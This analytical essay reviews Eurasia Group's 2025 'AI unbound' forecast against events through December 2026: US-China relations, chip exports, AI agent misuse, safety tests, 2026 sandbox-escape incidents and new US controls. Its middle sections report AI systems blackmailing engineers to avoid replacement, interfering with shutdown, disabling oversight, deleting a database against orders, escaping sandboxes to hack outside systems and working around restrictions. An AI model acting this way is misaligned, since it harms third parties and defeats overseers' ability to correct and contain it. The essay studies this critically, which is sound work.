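The United States and China reached no agreement on AI safety in 2025, in line with the seventh forecast, and do not appear to have held official talks on it. Under Biden, the two governments had met once to discuss AI, in Geneva in May 2024, six months before Biden and Xi Jinping reached their agreement on nuclear weapons. There is no public record of a second round in 2025, and Washington did not announce a new AI dialogue until September 2026. The closest thing to an opening was China's account of the October summit between Trump and Xi, which listed AI among the areas where the two countries might cooperate.

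Eurasia Group based this forecast on a much larger one. Risk 3 on its 2025 list was a "US-China breakdown", in which tariffs and retaliation would lead to "unmanaged decoupling" of the two economies. Bremmer and Kupchan expected the average tariff on Chinese goods to roughly double, to about 25 per cent, by the end of the year. They thought China would respond by restricting exports of critical minerals, and they saw no basis for a compromise.

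For several months, events seemed to match Eurasia Group's forecast or be worse. Post (2025) reported in *Eurasia Group Predicts Top Geopolitical Risks for 2025* that Trump added 10 per cent to tariffs on Chinese imports in early February and that China retaliated. By mid-April the new American tariffs had reached 145 per cent and the Chinese ones 125 per cent. Negotiators meeting in Geneva cut both sharply in May. In October China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics, cars and weapons, and Trump threatened another 100 per cent tariff.

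Trump and Xi then agreed on a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. China suspended its new mineral controls for a year, while Trump cut some tariffs and suspended a rule that extended American export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. By Trump's figure, the tariff on Chinese goods was still about 47 per cent. Bremmer and Kupchan underestimated the tariffs and foresaw the mineral controls, but they were wrong about the outcome. GZERO Media's *Revisiting the top geopolitical risks of 2025* (2025) concluded that relations broke down "far more briefly than expected", because Trump backed off once Beijing hit back. Eurasia Group's *Top Risks 2026* (2026) classed imminent conflict between the two countries as a red herring.

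The forecast in "AI unbound" came true, but not clearly for the reason it gave. Bremmer and Kupchan predicted that mistrust from a worsening relationship between the United States and China would prevent an agreement on AI safety. The relationship stopped getting worse, and there was still no agreement. The mistrust may have outlasted the tariff war, since the truce settled none of the underlying rivalry. But it is at least as likely that neither government made AI safety a priority. Trump and Xi negotiated over soybeans, minerals and tariffs, which had immediate costs for both of them.

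### The reversal on chips

Bremmer and Kupchan also expected Trump's security officials to keep Biden's restrictions on advanced chips and make licences harder to get. They were right until the summer. Nvidia had designed the H20, a slower version of its AI chips, to stay within Biden's export limits. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence to sell it to China, which in practice stopped sales. Nvidia expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion as a result.

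In July the administration said it would grant the licences after all, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of its revenue from those sales. On 8 December, less than six weeks after Busan, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25 per cent. The H200 can do more than six times as many calculations per second as the H20. Trump excluded Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation of chips.

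It is unclear how much of this was China's doing. Beijing had shown in the spring and again in October that it could cut off minerals American industry needed, which surely made the White House more willing to deal. But Nvidia had also lobbied hard to regain the Chinese market, and some of Trump's advisers argued that selling chips would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Once the H20 was available again, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it, partly because they wanted them to use Chinese chips. This makes it less likely that Beijing had forced Washington to allow the sales.

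### GZERO's review

In December 2025, GZERO Media graded its parent company's ten forecasts in *Top risks of 2025, reviewed*. It called the US–China breakdown "the least accurate prediction" and "AI unbound" the "toughest risk to evaluate, because so much AI development occurs out of view". It said the AI forecast "may have been a bit early" because China had forced the Trump administration to allow chip exports and the Communist Party was able to manage any risk of AI disruption to its politics.

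The point about chips seems to support the forecast. Computing power was one of the shortages that Bremmer and Kupchan thought could restrain AI, and export controls had kept it scarce for Chinese developers. By relaxing those controls, Trump removed one of the few constraints any government was imposing on frontier AI, although they were meant to preserve an American lead, not to make AI safer. GZERO may have meant that the chip deal showed the rivalry cooling, which could make a reckless race less likely. But that would be a reason to mark down Risk 3, which GZERO had already done. More chips in China would probably still speed up AI development there.

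The Communist Party's control of AI is more relevant, but it supports a narrower conclusion than GZERO drew from it. China has required public chatbots to follow its censorship rules since 2023, and in September 2025 it began to require labels on AI-generated content. This shows that a government can restrain AI companies when it feels threatened, which Bremmer and Kupchan hardly considered. But a chatbot that avoids forbidden political topics may still help someone write malicious software or be hard to control in other ways. "AI unbound" was about accidents, misuse and loss of control across the world, and political stability in one country is weak evidence about those risks.

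GZERO is partly responsible for its difficulty in judging the forecast. Much of what companies build is hidden from the public, but most of "AI unbound" was about what governments would do in public. GZERO could have checked whether Trump repealed the Biden order, whether Congress passed a law and whether Washington and Beijing signed anything. The forecast was right on all three, so the firm may have graded itself too harshly. It was more lenient about timing, since a forecast for 2025 that came "a bit early" would have been wrong.

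## AI behaviour, incidents and new controls, 2025 to December 2026

### Agents and their misuse in 2025

Forecast 8 was that AI agents would act with minimal human oversight and help people manipulate markets and spread disinformation. Agents became able to do more on their own. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. OpenAI's o1, one of the best models when "AI unbound" came out, managed about 40 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, managed almost five hours. That estimate is rough, with a range from under two hours to about twenty, and most of the tasks involved software. The model also fails half the time on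 tasks of that length, so someone needs to check its work.

People did not always check what AI agents were doing. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the investor Jason Lemkin's live database after he had told it not to change anything, though he recovered the data.

The most serious known misuse of an AI agent in 2025 was an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November. A group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial firms and government agencies, and had broken into a few of them. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and people stepped in for only four to six important decisions per campaign. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting stolen passwords that did not work. Outside researchers complained that Anthropic had published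 too little for them to check its account. But even if its percentages are too high, an agent did a great deal of harmful work with little supervision. "AI unbound" did not mention hacking, which became the main danger from agents in 2025 and even more so in 2026.

Some evidence on disinformation comes from Anthropic, which reported in April 2025 that a commercial operation had used Claude to run about 100 fake social media accounts and to decide when each should comment on, like or share a post. None of the posts went viral.

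Little evidence supports the forecast about market manipulation. There is no well-documented case from 2025 of anyone manipulating a market with an AI agent. The closest evidence is a simulation by the economists Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji, *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), in which trading programs learned to collude without being told to. This makes Eurasia Group's worry about trading agents more plausible, but the market was artificial and nobody was trying to manipulate it.

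### Resistance to control in 2025

Developers reported several of the "increasing signs of resistance to human control" that Eurasia Group had predicted in forecast 9. In May 2025 Anthropic described a test in which Claude Opus 4, playing an assistant at a fictional company, learned that the company would replace it. In 84 per cent of runs it tried to blackmail the engineer responsible. Anthropic then tried similar scenarios on 16 models from several developers, and most would sometimes do the same. In tests by Palisade Research, an independent group, OpenAI's o3 interfered with its own shutdown in 7 of 100 runs despite instructions to allow it.

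It is harder to establish that these signs were "increasing" than that they existed. The tests changed from year to year, and researchers who run more tests will find more bad behaviour. Anthropic had also designed its scenarios to leave the model few good options. Some results showed improvement. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that special training had cut o3's rate of covert rule-breaking from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent, though part of the drop may have come from models recognising that they were in a test. Bremmer and Kupchan could have cited OpenAI's report from December 2024, a month before they published, that o1 sometimes tried to switch off its oversight in tests.

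No catastrophic AI accident occurred in 2025, and there is no public evidence of an uncontrollable "breakout" that year. The closest development was progress on self-replication, which Eurasia Group's "AI unbound" forecast had also predicted. Britain's AI Security Institute reported that success rates in its tests of the skills needed for self-replication rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. The tests used simplified tasks in controlled settings, so the forecast was close to right only if it meant a laboratory demonstration rather than copies spreading on the internet.

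### "AI eats its users"

In January 2026 Eurasia Group again ranked AI eighth, but its focus moved from control to AI companies' business models. It expected AI-driven investment to exceed $3 trillion by 2030 and thought the need to justify that spending would push companies to repeat what social media had done, but faster. It predicted that they would put advertising into conversations, build companions that exploit users' insecurities, and sell erotica to keep people hooked. As evidence that the habit was forming, the firm cited a survey in which 42 per cent of American high-school students said that they or their friends had used AI for companionship.

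Eurasia Group presented this as a consequence of "AI unbound", since companies without rules could do whatever made money. The introduction was as gloomy about governance as the previous year's, calling AI the greatest opportunity and danger humanity had ever created, "with next to no governance, alignment, or coordination" (quoted in Axios' *Ian Bremmer*, 2026). But the firm now thought the threat was a decline in people's ability to think and feel, "not superhuman machines". It also stressed that the best models still made things up and were hard to use where errors have serious consequences.

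The harms described in the 2026 forecast are real, but Eurasia Group switched away from its 2025 forecast at an unlucky time. Six months later, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, an incident much closer to the 2025 forecast than to the 2026 one.

### The incidents of 2026

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI said in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* that it had paused internal access to a model built for long tasks. The model's persistence gave it more chances to take unwanted actions, and OpenAI's usual tests before deployment had missed some of these actions. The same month, OpenAI disclosed that during testing its models had escaped their sandbox, a sealed computing environment, and compromised parts of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

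Other developers had similar incidents. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three in which Claude models had reached real outside systems, according to the Chinese newspaper 北京商报 in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). Two affected companies had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. The newspaper called these incidents escapes, but Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) explained that the models did not technically escape because they had internet access by accident. Meta reported that one of its models had hacked a third party's system after an outside tester set up the test wrongly, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office.

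On 20 September an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. Monitors raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. OpenAI considered this incident less serious than the one in July, but it is still worrying because, according to Beijing Business Today (北京商报), the model's training already penalised this kind of escape. OpenAI abandoned that training run and planned a new one with more work on the model's behaviour.

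On 9 October, Anthropic also disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune reported that in one case a Claude model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police, who marked it as spam. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

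California sued OpenAI in November. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleged that OpenAI's agents had escaped containment more than 80 times and launched unauthorised cyberattacks (Katz, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*). He also accused the company of obstructing state investigations (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*) and making deceptive claims about safety (Scripps News, 2026, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*). No court has ruled on these claims. If the figure of 80 is right, the public had heard about only a small share of the escapes.

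These incidents are better evidence for forecast 9 than anything from 2025, because they involved real systems rather than invented scenarios. In the cases with a public explanation, the models mostly seem to have treated a restriction as an obstacle to completing a task. Bremmer made a similar point about the Hugging Face incident in GZERO Media's *Lack of AI governance is a real threat* (2026), comparing it to the "paperclip problem", a thought experiment in which an AI does terrible damage while single-mindedly pursuing a harmless goal. None of the incidents shows a model trying to avoid shutdown, and the July escape, though literally a breakout, was not uncontrollable. GZERO's verdict that the AI forecast came early now looks sounder than the reasons it gave.

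### Washington changes course

By the time of the Hugging Face incident, the Trump administration had already begun to reverse its policy. In May 2026 CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, made testing agreements with more developers, in addition to its existing ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. Trump's June executive order set up voluntary evaluations and asked developers to give the government early access to their strongest models. Later that month, citing security concerns, the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*), which was much stricter than the rules the White House had been attacking a year earlier.

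Tina Nguyen, a reporter at The Verge, gave three causes, according to a summary in The Week's *AI*. Anthropic's new Mythos model was so good at hacking that it "spooked the national security apparatus". Other countries had begun writing their own AI rules. And David Sacks, the venture capitalist who had argued for deregulation as Trump's AI adviser, lost that job in March.

Mythos was probably the main reason the administration changed its policy. It best explains why the administration concentrated on testing models before release and worried about who would get access to GPT-5.6. Foreign rules explain less, since Trump did not copy their binding duties. Sacks's departure probably made the change easier. Eurasia Group deserves some credit for foreseeing his influence, though it did not consider what would happen if he left.

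Some critics doubted that the new policy would have much effect. The plan discussed in the spring had a working group that included technology executives, and Parmy Olson of Bloomberg objected that this would let the executives "write the rules meant to police them". In August, according to Axios, the government had still not published the details of its voluntary review.

The summer's incidents put more pressure on Congress. Members worked on an "AI Kill Switch" bill in August, and by early December there were three larger proposals for regulating frontier AI. The newsletter Transformer compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

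| Proposal | What sets it apart |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for unintended actions that harm others, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

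None of the three was law in December 2026, and most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after Congress passed it. But the MONITOR Act would go further than California's vetoed SB 1047, because a developer would need the government's permission as well as its own judgement that the risk was reasonable.

### Talks with China

Bremmer was pessimistic about China throughout 2026. At the Munich Security Conference in February, he said there was "literally zero trust" between the United States and China on AI, in a clip from GZERO Media's *Ian Bremmer* (2026). In July he argued that regulation by one country alone could not work because many start-ups already used cheap Chinese models, according to GZERO Media's *Why AI needs a global referee* (2026).

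In September 2026 Washington announced an AI dialogue with Beijing and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. Neither government had done as much in 2025. In GZERO Media's video *The world isn't governing AI fast enough* (28 September 2026), Bremmer still thought the two countries were heading for confrontation.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but did not say what they were. China said AI should stay "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted that month that no written statement from the talks mentioned this. Almost two years on, Eurasia Group's seventh forecast, that a meaningful safety agreement was unlikely, had still not been proved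 wrong. An incident channel could matter a great deal in a crisis if both sides use it.

### Electricity and data centres

Eurasia Group's box on energy predicted a power shortage in 2025, and there was plenty of evidence of one. PJM, which runs the grid across 13 eastern states and Washington, DC, pays power stations to be available when demand peaks. The price it pays rose from about $29 per megawatt-day to about $270 in June 2025. PJM's December auction for a later year reached the price cap and still fell short of its capacity target. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November that he could end up with chips he could not plug in. But data centres did not cause a major blackout in Texas or the Washington area, and companies kept building them.

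Eurasia Group wrote in the box that a chatbot query takes about ten times the energy of a Google search, but that figure was already out of date. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in February 2025 that a typical ChatGPT query used about 0.3 watt-hours, a tenth of the older estimate behind the comparison. Total demand for electricity still rose, because people used AI much more and companies trained larger models.

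The box in "AI unbound" correctly predicted local "not in my backyard" opposition to data centres, which became a national issue. Data Center Watch, which tracks the opposition, counted $98 billion of projects that residents had helped to block or delay in the second quarter of 2025 alone. GZERO Media reported that by August 2026 people were objecting to energy costs and ugly buildings, and many distrusted the technology executives who profited from the data centres. In *Top Risks 2026*, Eurasia Group ranked energy second, under the title "Overpowered", and contrasted China's bet on electricity with America's bet on fossil fuels.

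### Why the controls came back

Forecast 10 tied meaningful constraints to shortages of data, compute, energy or funding. Power was scarce, but that does not explain why OpenAI slowed model development in 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which the company published in August, gives two reasons: the Hugging Face incident, and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability under OpenAI's safety policy. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

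OpenAI's caution was probably real, and not a cover for a shortage of computing power. OpenAI said its new monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitored, which would be an odd choice for a company that had run out. Its September pause began after an incident and ended less than two weeks later, once it had dealt with the gap. It also held back a finished product, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

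Washington acted earlier and for a somewhat different reason. The June order came before the Hugging Face escape, so that incident cannot have caused it. The most likely cause is the abilities Mythos had demonstrated. Public opinion was also moving against AI. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of Americans said they were more concerned than excited about its growing use, and only a tenth said the opposite. This probably made restrictions safer for politicians to support, though it is hard to find a measure that public opinion alone produced. Eurasia Group's hard limits might have affected politics only through opposition to data centres, which people disliked partly because of high electricity prices.

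Whether forecast 10 failed depends partly on whether voluntary measures count as "meaningful constraints". They do if the phrase means anything that slows frontier development. OpenAI stopped training its best models, delayed a release and took on large costs. Under the new system, staff must pause a run if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI has since let four outside organisations assess its safeguards from inside the company, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

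The counterargument is that OpenAI can undo these controls by itself. It decides when a pause ends, and its rivals do not have to pause at all. OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, which comes close to admitting that voluntary practice is not enough. It has also promised to work on industry standards "with or without government support", but companies could leave those standards when a competitor gets ahead, and Eurasia Group expected that kind of standard to fail.

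A stricter definition of meaningful constraint does not make the forecast correct. If only binding rules count, the obvious candidates are California's SB 53 and the EU's duties for frontier models, and legislators adopted both without any developer running out of resources. If those rules are also too weak to count, no meaningful constraint had arrived by December 2026 and the forecast remains untested.

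In August 2026 GZERO Media summarised Bremmer's view as "almost nobody is actually governing" AI. That is an exaggeration, since the European Commission gained the power to fine frontier developers that month, but the office responsible was tiny and the American review was voluntary. By then, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies had urged the US government to slow AI development. Bremmer said he was "increasingly convinced that they are right" but did not expect a slowdown.
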